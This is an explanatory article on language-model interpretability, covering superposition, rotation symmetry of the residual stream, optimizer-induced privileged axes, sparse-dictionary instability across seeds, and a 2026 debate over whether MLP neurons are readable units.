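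They also worked out how the network did it. Each feature activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 sets. When they moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature. A description made up of three numbers and a list of each feature's neurons reproduced the network with a loss 1.13 times the original, compared with about 28 times for ignoring half the features. This is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition, but the result depended on the choice of loss, and language models train on a different one.

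### How much a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first limits on such computation. One of their tasks was to compute a list of new features, each the AND of two particular input features, meaning that it is active only when both of them are.

In its simplest form, the proof counts the possible tasks. A list of M outputs can come in M! different orders, and the network's weights have to specify which order to produce, which takes about M log M bits. A network with a fixed number of layers and n neurons in each has on the order of n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Ignoring constants, that is about 100,000 features for 1,000 neurons, although the same neurons could store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that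 comes close to the n²/log n limit.

Shi and colleagues point out that the limit applies to a design that must be able to perform any task in the family when given the right weights. A single fixed task may need fewer neurons. For example, Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed how to compute the AND of every pair of inputs by connecting each neuron to a random subset of them. Each neuron fires when at least two of its inputs are active, and averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives an approximate AND for that pair. For inputs on separate axes, the required width grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, though for a million inputs that power is about 25 billion.

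The width a layer needs also depends on how success is defined. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, asked how wide a layer must be for separate readout neurons to compute the AND of every pair of its m stored features. They assumed random feature directions and k active features, with k far smaller than m. With a readout threshold halfway between the scores for one and two active features, the layer needs a width of about 16k log m for the expected number of errors to approach zero. With a better threshold, and requiring only that all the outputs be correct in almost every trial, about 2k log m is enough. Because the pairs share features, a few unlucky trials can produce many errors at once, which raises the average number of errors much more than the chance of having any.

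Hänni and colleagues also found that the AND of every pair of features can be read from a suitable random, untrained network. Reading a combination of features from a trained network therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that later layers use it. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes, much as neuroscientists had to stimulate the face patches.

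### From the toy to language models

The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition. Whether it does so in language models depends partly on whether their features resemble the toy model's. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the geometric shapes formed by the toy model's features would.

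The toy network's features are mostly independent of one another, whereas words and topics tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues did try some correlated features and found, for example, that when a network lacked room for two features that always appeared together, it stored a single combined direction for both. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that overlap between correlated features can improve the network's output, since the presence of one is evidence for the other. If so, features might overlap because they are related, even when the network has enough room to store them separately.

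The arrangement of features also depends on the training data. The toy model normally sees a fresh random input at every step. In a follow-up in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of research reports, researchers trained it on limited datasets instead. The features then often looked messy, but the hidden activity for individual training examples formed a simple pattern, which an analysis of features alone would have missed.

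Finding polysemantic neurons would not settle the question. Lecomte and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, found that random starting weights can lead several features to settle on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. A match in how performance improves with size is also indirect evidence, because it does not show what causes the improvement. The toy model predicts that loss will fall in inverse proportion to width, an exponent of 1, and Liu and colleagues (2025) found an exponent of 0.91 when they compared open language models.

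If language models use superposition, their connections are harder to interpret, as well as their neurons. In the pentagon, WᵀW contains a weight of 0.309 from feature 1 to the output for feature 2, which exists only because the two arrows overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, beyond single examples.

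The toy network also avoids the problem that a starting point is supposed to solve. The experimenters wrote the list of features themselves, so they could name every unit of interest before training began, and they could read each feature's direction from a column of W. Nobody has such a list for a language model. The list also lets researchers match features between two toy networks, though the networks can still differ in which features interfere. Five interchangeable features can be arranged around a pentagon in 12 different orders, and the order determines which pairs can interfere harmfully.

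## The residual stream of a transformer, a space with no built-in axes

Without a list of a language model's features, an investigator has to look for units in the model itself. The residual stream is a natural place to start because it carries what each layer passes on to later ones. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the residual stream holds a separate list of numbers for each token. The list starts as the word embedding. Each layer then adds to it twice, once from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and once from a feed-forward block of MLP neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the list into a prediction of the next token.

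If the residual stream has no privileged basis, its 300th coordinate is no more meaningful than any other direction.

### The rotation argument

Let h be the stream at one token, a column of d numbers. A block reads the stream by multiplying h by a matrix A. It does some computation on the result, then multiplies by a matrix B to produce an update u, which it adds to h. Let R be a d × d rotation matrix. Rotations preserve length, and the transpose Rᵀ undoes R. The engineer makes two changes:

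1. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by R. The embedding E becomes RE, and each B becomes RB.
2. Multiply everything that reads from the stream by the inverse. Each A becomes ARᵀ, and the final matrix changes in the same way.

If we ignore normalization for now, the stream starts as Rh. The first block reads ARᵀRh, which equals Ah, so it does the same computation as before. It then writes Ru instead of u, and the stream becomes Rh + Ru = R(h + u), which is the old result rotated. The same happens in every later block, and the final matrix removes the rotation before the model makes its prediction.

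Real transformers also normalize the stream before each block reads it. The common method, RMSNorm, divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation R doesn't change that number, so normalizing Rh gives R times the normalized h, and the argument still works. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this as a theorem. It also deals exactly with the learned gain that RMSNorm usually applies to each coordinate. The gains do depend on the axes, but a reading matrix always comes next, so the engineer can multiply them into that matrix and delete them from the normalization step.

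The other complication is LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This removes the stream's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so the architecture singles out that direction. The engineer can move the subtraction into the embedding and the writing matrices, and fold LayerNorm's learned offset into the biases of the reading matrices. The converted network uses plain RMSNorm and computes the same function, and its residual stream can be rotated in any way.

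The freedom to change axes is limited to rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, because stretching the stream along one direction would change the length that normalization divides by. Some designs also normalize a block's output before adding it to the stream, which gives the stream built-in axes. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the learned gains in these designs have no reading matrix to absorb them, so a rotation changes what the network computes.

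Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has two coordinates. Let R be the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which rotates vectors by about 53 degrees. One ReLU neuron reads the stream with weights (1, 2) and writes its activation along (1, 0). For simplicity, normalization here divides a vector by its length.

| Step | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
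| After normalization | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Neuron's reading weights | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Neuron's activation | 2 | 2 |
| Update | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| New stream | (6, 3) | (1.2, 6.6) |

Rotating (6, 3) gives (1.2, 6.6), so the next block can continue in the same way. The neuron's activation is 2 in both networks because the rotation doesn't affect the space where the ReLU acts. But the first coordinate of the stream starts at 4 in one network and 0 in the other, so someone who carefully studied what that coordinate responds to would reach different conclusions about two networks that behave identically.

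Engineers use this freedom to make models smaller. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the stream so that its coordinates ran from the most variable direction to the least, then deleted the last ones. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on test tasks. Each block had its own best rotation, so they added a matrix between blocks to convert from one rotation to the next. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotation to run models with 4-bit numbers. Four bits allow only 16 values, and a single huge coordinate forces those values far apart. Rotation reduces this problem by spreading the coordinate's size over all the others. Pruning methods still rely on the same symmetry, including the one in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026).

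### Axes made by the optimizer

If the axes are arbitrary, very large coordinates should be rare, because a strong feature would normally contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. But Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the model's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values.

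To avoid depending on a cutoff, they measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. A stream without special axes should have a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activity along randomly rotated axes.

They then tested the possible causes:

- *LayerNorm.* They trained a model with a normalization method that treats all axes alike. The extreme coordinates remained.
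- *Rounding errors.* Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model hardly changed its loss, which also confirmed the rotation argument in practice.
- *The layers' shared coordinates.* They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and all its layers. The stream now had a kurtosis of 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used. When every read and write had its own rotation, the extremes almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as the original.

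This left the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, as the main suspected cause. Most transformers learn with Adam, which scales each weight's step separately by the recent size of that weight's gradient. When the gradient for two weights is (1, 0), Adam's first step moves them in the direction (1, 0). If R rotates the problem so that the gradient becomes (0.6, 0.8), Adam scales both components to the same size and moves in the direction (1, 1). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would move along (0.6, 0.8), the rotated version of its original step.

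Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with GPT-2 models, where kurtosis was 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD. Their modified version of Adam, which takes its steps in rotated coordinates, removed the extreme values without making the models worse. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found fewer extreme values with smaller learning rates and with settings that make Adam less adaptive.

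Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found the same effect inside attention heads. Singh started with pairs of networks that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation within each head. Trained with ordinary gradient descent, the two networks in a pair kept computing the same function, but with Adam they diverged at the first step. Singh also notes that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam. Adam therefore gives the stream preferred axes without favoring any order for them, so there is no reason to expect coordinate 300 of one model to match coordinate 300 of another.

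These results weaken the claim that the stream has no privileged basis. The claim holds for the architecture, apart from the exceptions above, but training with Adam makes some coordinates stand out. These coordinates are not yet useful as units of analysis. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they don't correspond to any meaningful feature, because the same ones are extreme whatever the input. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features align with them, which would make the coordinates more interesting, but give no details.

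### Layers, heads, experts and token positions

A transformer does have parts that rotating the stream would not change. Its layers come in a fixed order. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head draws information from its own selection of earlier tokens. Some models also have experts, which are alternative feed-forward blocks, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Every number in the stream also belongs to a particular token position. An investigator can name all of these in advance, much as an anatomist can name a fold of the brain.

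Token positions provide a clear example of a function tied to a place. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium, although it usually says little about the text. They argue that because a head's attention must add up to 1, a head with nothing relevant to attend to needs somewhere harmless to put it. The first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. When they changed the attention formula so that a head could attend to nothing, the first token's share fell from 46% to 4% in a small model. When they let the first ten tokens attend to one another, attention in a different model concentrated on the fifth token instead.

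Most positions have no fixed role, because the word at position 40 changes from text to text. Layers and experts are coarse because each contains many neurons and handles many topics, so finding that a fact depends on layer 12 narrows the search without explaining anything.

Attention heads are smaller, but they can also share functions. In *Further investigation of attention superposition*, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly describe a toy model that had to reproduce more attention patterns than it had heads, and its solution resembled the geometry of the toy model of superposition. A head also has no built-in axes. Its attention depends only on the product of two matrices, so an engineer can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them without changing the result, although some ways of encoding token position restrict the choice of matrix.

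### Sparse dictionaries as substitute units

Because the coordinates are arbitrary and the landmarks are coarse, researchers turn to sparse dictionaries. The usual tool for learning one is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the stream as a short sum of directions. It computes

z = σ(Ch + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

where C and D are learned matrices, c and b are learned biases, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of D is a direction, and z gives the strength of each direction for the current token. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping few entries of z active. In *Towards Universality* (2024), for example, the stream had 768 coordinates and the dictionary had 24,576 directions. If an engineer rotates the stream, rotating the dictionary's directions with it leaves z unchanged, so the dictionary doesn't depend on the arbitrary axes.

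Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* made the method popular in 2023 by applying it to the MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. One author rated a total of 162 neurons and dictionary directions and found the directions much easier to interpret. One person's ratings are weak evidence, but the result encouraged others to apply dictionaries to the residual streams of large models.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison with 481 people and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. For ResNet50, participants were right 83.5% of the time for dictionary directions and 78.8% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

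In some trials, participants could succeed without noticing what the unit detected. If all the activating images showed fish and the others showed dogs, for example, they could sort the new images by animal. Colin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with contrasting images from similar categories. The gap widened, with participants scoring 85.1% for directions and 76.2% for neurons. For VGG16, the scores were 81.5% and 77.1%. The advantage of directions was modest, and participants did well with neurons too. Each dictionary had only ten directions, learned from the 300 images that most activated one neuron, so the experiment did not test the large dictionaries that researchers use on language models. It also compared directions with neurons, which have a privileged basis, rather than with the coordinates of a residual stream.

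### Different seeds, different dictionaries

A dictionary starts training from random numbers set by a seed. If its directions were the network's real units, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the seed and matched their features one to one. Only 30% of features had a close counterpart when the dictionaries had 131,000 features and were trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a smaller dictionary on Pythia 160M. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, so a single run misses features that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

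The share of features that match between seeds depends on the dictionary's size and training method. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched in dictionaries of 512 features, but only 54.5% did in dictionaries of 32,768. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an older training method. Researchers use large dictionaries to find rare features, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that rare features are the most likely to change between seeds.

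Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most features recurred in almost every dictionary or almost none. The stable ones often responded to phrases or broader meanings, while the unstable ones tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

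The unstable features also contributed less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Removing the stable features still damaged the predictions much more.

Although the unstable directions rarely recurred, together they covered much the same region of the stream in every run. The rotation problem therefore returns on a smaller scale, because the dictionaries have different axes within that region. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change to the training procedure that makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike. But two dictionaries can also match because the training procedure pushes them towards the same result. *Aligned Training* says that an earlier fix seemed to work only because its dictionaries started from the same initial values.

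### Readable features in random networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether a language model can describe a feature and then use the description to predict where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with randomized weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for larger models. When they instead gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, the scores fell close to chance.

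A random network can pass the test because it processes a given word the same way each time. A dictionary can then find a direction for "Tuesday", and a label for that direction will be correct even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature, and found that features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of trained models but not of random ones. Dictionaries of trained models may therefore still contain nontrivial features, but a good label is poor evidence that the model learned a feature or uses it.

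### Matching two trained networks

A researcher can begin studying a new transformer with its coordinates, which are precise but mostly arbitrary, or with landmarks such as heads, which are stable but coarse. Dictionary directions become available only through analysis. Researchers link them to functions by reading the texts that activate them and, more convincingly, by removing the directions. They have found some directions in the stream that almost every dictionary recovers, and other regions where the dictionaries agree on no axes.

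Matching units between separately trained networks requires fitting a correspondence between them. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) tried to align two small GPT-2-style models trained from different random starts. They reordered one model's heads and MLP neurons and applied a single rotation to its whole residual stream. These changes did not affect what that model computed. They then averaged the two models' weights in various proportions. If the parts correspond, the mixtures should work about as well as the originals.

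Without any matching, the worst mixture's loss was 4.35 higher than expected from the two original models. Reordering the stream's coordinates, without rotating them, reduced this barrier to 1.58, and allowing a full rotation reduced it to 0.41. Both models were trained with Adam, so if Adam favored the same axes in each, reordering should have been nearly enough. The same method removed the barrier completely for small image models.

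*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) moved both models towards each other and reduced the barrier between two Pythia models with a billion parameters each from 4.60 to 0.23. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, and Li and Shen could not determine why. A low barrier is good evidence that two networks share an overall organization, but it does not confirm each individual pairing. An investigator also needs both finished networks to find the rotation, whereas a geneticist can look up a locus in a new person from its position in the reference genome.

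Individual units match less well. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared MLP neurons in five models trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5% consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), the share rose to nearly 6% during training, and removing these neurons affected predictions far more than removing others. *Towards Universality* matches each dictionary feature with the feature in a second model whose activity correlates best with it over a million tokens, which works even when the two models have different architectures. But because this method pairs features by what they respond to, it first requires a dictionary for each model.

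Even the behaviour of models trained from different random seeds does not always match. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models did not. Predictions of common words and grammatical words converged faster than those of rare ones, so two models may have more counterparts for some parts of language than for others.

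## Neurons in language models: the 2026 dispute over whether they are readable

An engineer can freely rotate a transformer's residual stream, but not the activations of the MLP neurons that read from it and write to it. This makes MLP neurons the best candidates for natural units inside a language model. By 2023 most interpretability researchers had stopped using them as units of analysis, because a typical neuron seemed to respond to many unrelated things. In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

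### What fixes a neuron's axis

In many current models, each MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream h. One sum goes through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that hardly changes large positive numbers and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The neuron multiplies the result by the other sum to get its activation:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here g and u are the neuron's two lists of reading weights. The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, where w is its fixed list of writing weights. The first sum acts as a gate, as these four cases show:

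| First sum (gate) | Second sum | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | adds a lot of w |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | subtracts a lot of w |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 | almost none |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 | almost none |

The same neuron can add w or subtract it at different times, so researchers often study the two signs separately and call them the neuron's poles.

The multiplication happens neuron by neuron, which ties the computation to the neurons' axes. Suppose two neurons have gate values of (1, 0) after the SiLU and second sums of (0, 1). Both activations are then zero. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the activations become (−0.5, 0.5). No later rotation can turn those back into zeros, so the rotated model computes something different, and the choice of axes is not arbitrary. Renumbering the neurons, or flipping the signs of a neuron's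 u and w together, doesn't change the output, so a neuron's number and sign are arbitrary.

### Why researchers gave neurons up

The case against interpreting individual neurons began with the image classifier InceptionV1. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. In 2020 this circuit became the first published example of superposition. InceptionV1 also contained a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could easily interpret almost no neurons in the model's last layer.

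Neurons in language models seemed just as hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Shone and Dunlap give two more reasons. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, so understanding a neuron in one layer might not help with the next. Facts also seemed to be spread across many neurons, which would make them hard to find or remove. Sparse dictionaries appeared to avoid all of these problems, but using them meant studying a second, learned model in place of the original.

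### Small circuits made of neurons

One way to test neurons without judging what they mean is to count how many a model needs for a task, then compare that with the number of dictionary directions it needs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on subject-verb agreement. For example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

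They changed the subject from plural to singular and noted how much each neuron's activation changed. Multiplying that change by the sensitivity of the verb choice to the neuron gave the neuron a score. They ranked neurons this way on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the top ones as the circuit. Then they tested the circuit on 40 new pairs in two ways:

- *Faithfulness.* They held everything outside the circuit at its average activity. If the full model prefers the right verb by 5 points, a model with every unit held at its average prefers it by 1, and the circuit alone by 4.8, then faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. A perfect circuit scores 1.
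- *Completeness.* They held the circuit itself at its average and left the rest alone. If the preference falls to 1.2 points, the score is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 0.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, averaged over four versions of the task. Dictionaries needed about as many units. With an older ranking method, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than dictionaries did. The newer method can't have created the small circuit artificially, because the final tests ran on the original model. Some other method might find even smaller circuits in dictionaries.

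Arora and colleagues also compared a layer's activations with its output, which is the same information after multiplication by the writing weights. They found that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, and suggest this is because activations have a privileged basis and outputs do not. The comparison is unusually well controlled, since both descriptions come from the same layer of the same model, and it is some of the best evidence that the neurons' axes matter to the computation.

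Another advantage of neurons over dictionaries is that they leave no reconstruction error. A dictionary reproduces a layer only approximately, and the error can be an important part of a circuit even though nobody can interpret it.

Choosing between "have" and "has" is a narrow task, but Arora and colleagues also studied a two-step question, in which the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activity changed the answer. An investigator who finds a small circuit knows where to look, though the neurons in it could still be hard to read.

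### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which appeared on 15 October 2026, extended the argument from small circuits to whole networks. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

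Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers had since invented to help deep networks learn. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% of the retrained network's. If the original neurons were hard to interpret because the network had too few of them, these changes should not have fixed the problem.

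Cammarata has also reinterpreted the two famous examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and cars have in common. This can be tested by checking whether the neuron also responds to V shapes on other things. In the second example, a car detector fed into dog neurons, but Cammarata found that no later neuron reads the combination, so the network cannot be using those neurons to store the car. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit whose structure could make it an example of superposition.

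Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He understands superposition to predict that a network with too little capacity will combine unrelated things. The smaller versions instead had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, which larger versions split into neurons for particular kinds. This is good evidence that these networks don't combine features arbitrarily, but weaker evidence against superposition in general. When the toy model of superposition had too little capacity, it also merged features that always occurred together, and different kinds of car have a lot in common.

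Cammarata's alternative explanation for mixed neurons is recursive generalization. Early in training, a neuron responds to one thing. It then extends to related things, and from those to things related to them. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combined two unrelated things. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed its least readable neurons, they too seemed to extend from one feature to related ones.

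Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have a single main job, counting minor offshoots as part of that job. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He calls these audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on the auditor's threshold for weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, so counting weak activations makes its job look broader.

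The auditing tool also made mistakes. It reported unrelated functions for a *Titanic* neuron, but closer inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

### Sparsity, modes and descriptions

On 10 November, Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose feed-forward layers consist of many experts. They reasoned that neurons could fail as units in three ways: a neuron might have no identifiable role of its own, it might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs to describe briefly, or its descriptions might be too vague to predict when it fires.

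They ranked the neurons in the chosen experts by activation strength and set the weakest 92.2% to zero for every token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect when their activation was in the top or bottom 3% of its range. The weak activations, which had made neurons look so mixed, therefore matter less than they seemed to.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. They defined a mode as a group of occasions on which a neuron had similar connections. Two texts can look unrelated and still belong to the same mode if the neuron serves the same function in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, were genuinely polysemantic but had few modes.

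AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test isn't very demanding, because a description as vague as "something about cooking" would separate most cookery texts from random ones. Simulating a neuron's activations from its description is harder. Switching off a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. This figure covers only places where the neuron was strongly active. The descriptions also helped a model write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

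Random directions can look as coherent as neurons, so a convincing description doesn't prove that an axis is special. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines. Their ablation suggests that the important activity is concentrated along the neurons' own axes, because deleting all but the largest 7.8% of activations raised the loss only slightly. Randomly rotating the layer's axes would make the distribution of each set of activations roughly bell-shaped. The largest 7.8% would then contain only about 38% of the total squared activity, and deleting the rest would probably harm the model badly.

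Some of this concentration would appear even in an untrained network, where perhaps half the gates would be closed, so many neurons would contribute little. But closing half the gates would not make 92% of activations nearly dispensable, so training must have increased the concentration.

### What a neuron writes

Researchers have usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap instead looked at the neuron's output weights. A neuron can respond to many things, but it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled up or down and sometimes reversed.

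They put that vector into words with the J-lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, a researcher nudges the residual stream at some layer, records how it changes at the final layer, and averages the results over many texts to get a matrix J for the layer that was nudged. Multiplying a neuron's w by J, and then by the matrix that produces the model's predictions, gives a score for each token. The tokens with the highest scores are those the neuron tends to make more likely.

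For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to write "John" in answer to two questions that have little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it does this through its negative pole, when its gate is open and it subtracts w. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

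In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers, which answers the worry that each layer represents concepts in its own way. They confirmed that facts are distributed, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an investigator could still interpret them.

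The J-lens misses some of what a model computes, which could make these results look better than they are. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and they think these concepts sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Neurons that mainly contribute to that processing may have effects that no list of words describes well.

### What counts as one job

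The two sides often disagree more about definitions than about measurements. In August 2026, three months before Shone and Dunlap's work, Turner, Wu and Batson, also at Anthropic, still described neurons as polysemantic. They wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on the context. The "John" neuron is polysemantic by that standard because it takes part in recalling two unrelated facts, but by Shone and Dunlap's standard it has one output and is easy to read.

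Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). The "iy" neuron's growth, for example, makes sense in retrospect, but someone who knew that it detected "iy" would not have guessed that it also responds to "do it yourself". If any chain of small steps counts as one job, almost any mixture of responses might qualify, and learning a neuron's job would not help to predict its behaviour. Cammarata replies in the essay that the exact percentage matters much less than why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for a theory of how networks learn, but an investigator who wants to know when a neuron will fire needs a stricter standard for "readable".

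The tests by Tigges and colleagues partly meet this objection, because they required descriptions to predict activity. But a prediction can succeed on ordinary text and fail elsewhere. In the post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people took up this research largely to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters proposes testing neurons on nonsense, on attempts to break a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and suggests that an explanation should at least predict more than a person could by just reading the prompt. A rare mode like the one for tornadoes would hardly affect an average over ordinary text, but it could matter in an unusual case.

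### How much the weak activations matter

A 2.9% rise in loss can mean substantial damage to a model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made the same point about sparse autoencoders. Inserting one of the best available at a single layer usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Small differences in loss can matter this much because much of the loss comes from text that no model could predict. If a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058, almost a fifth of the 0.3 that better training could still remove. Nanda agreed with Bushnaq's general point but cautioned that converting loss into computing power is difficult in practice.

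A small rise in average loss can also come from large rises on a few tokens. If all tokens started with the same loss, a 2.9% rise could mean that the loss nearly quadrupled on one token in 100 and did not change on the rest. Weak activations may matter most in the hard cases that people particularly want to understand.

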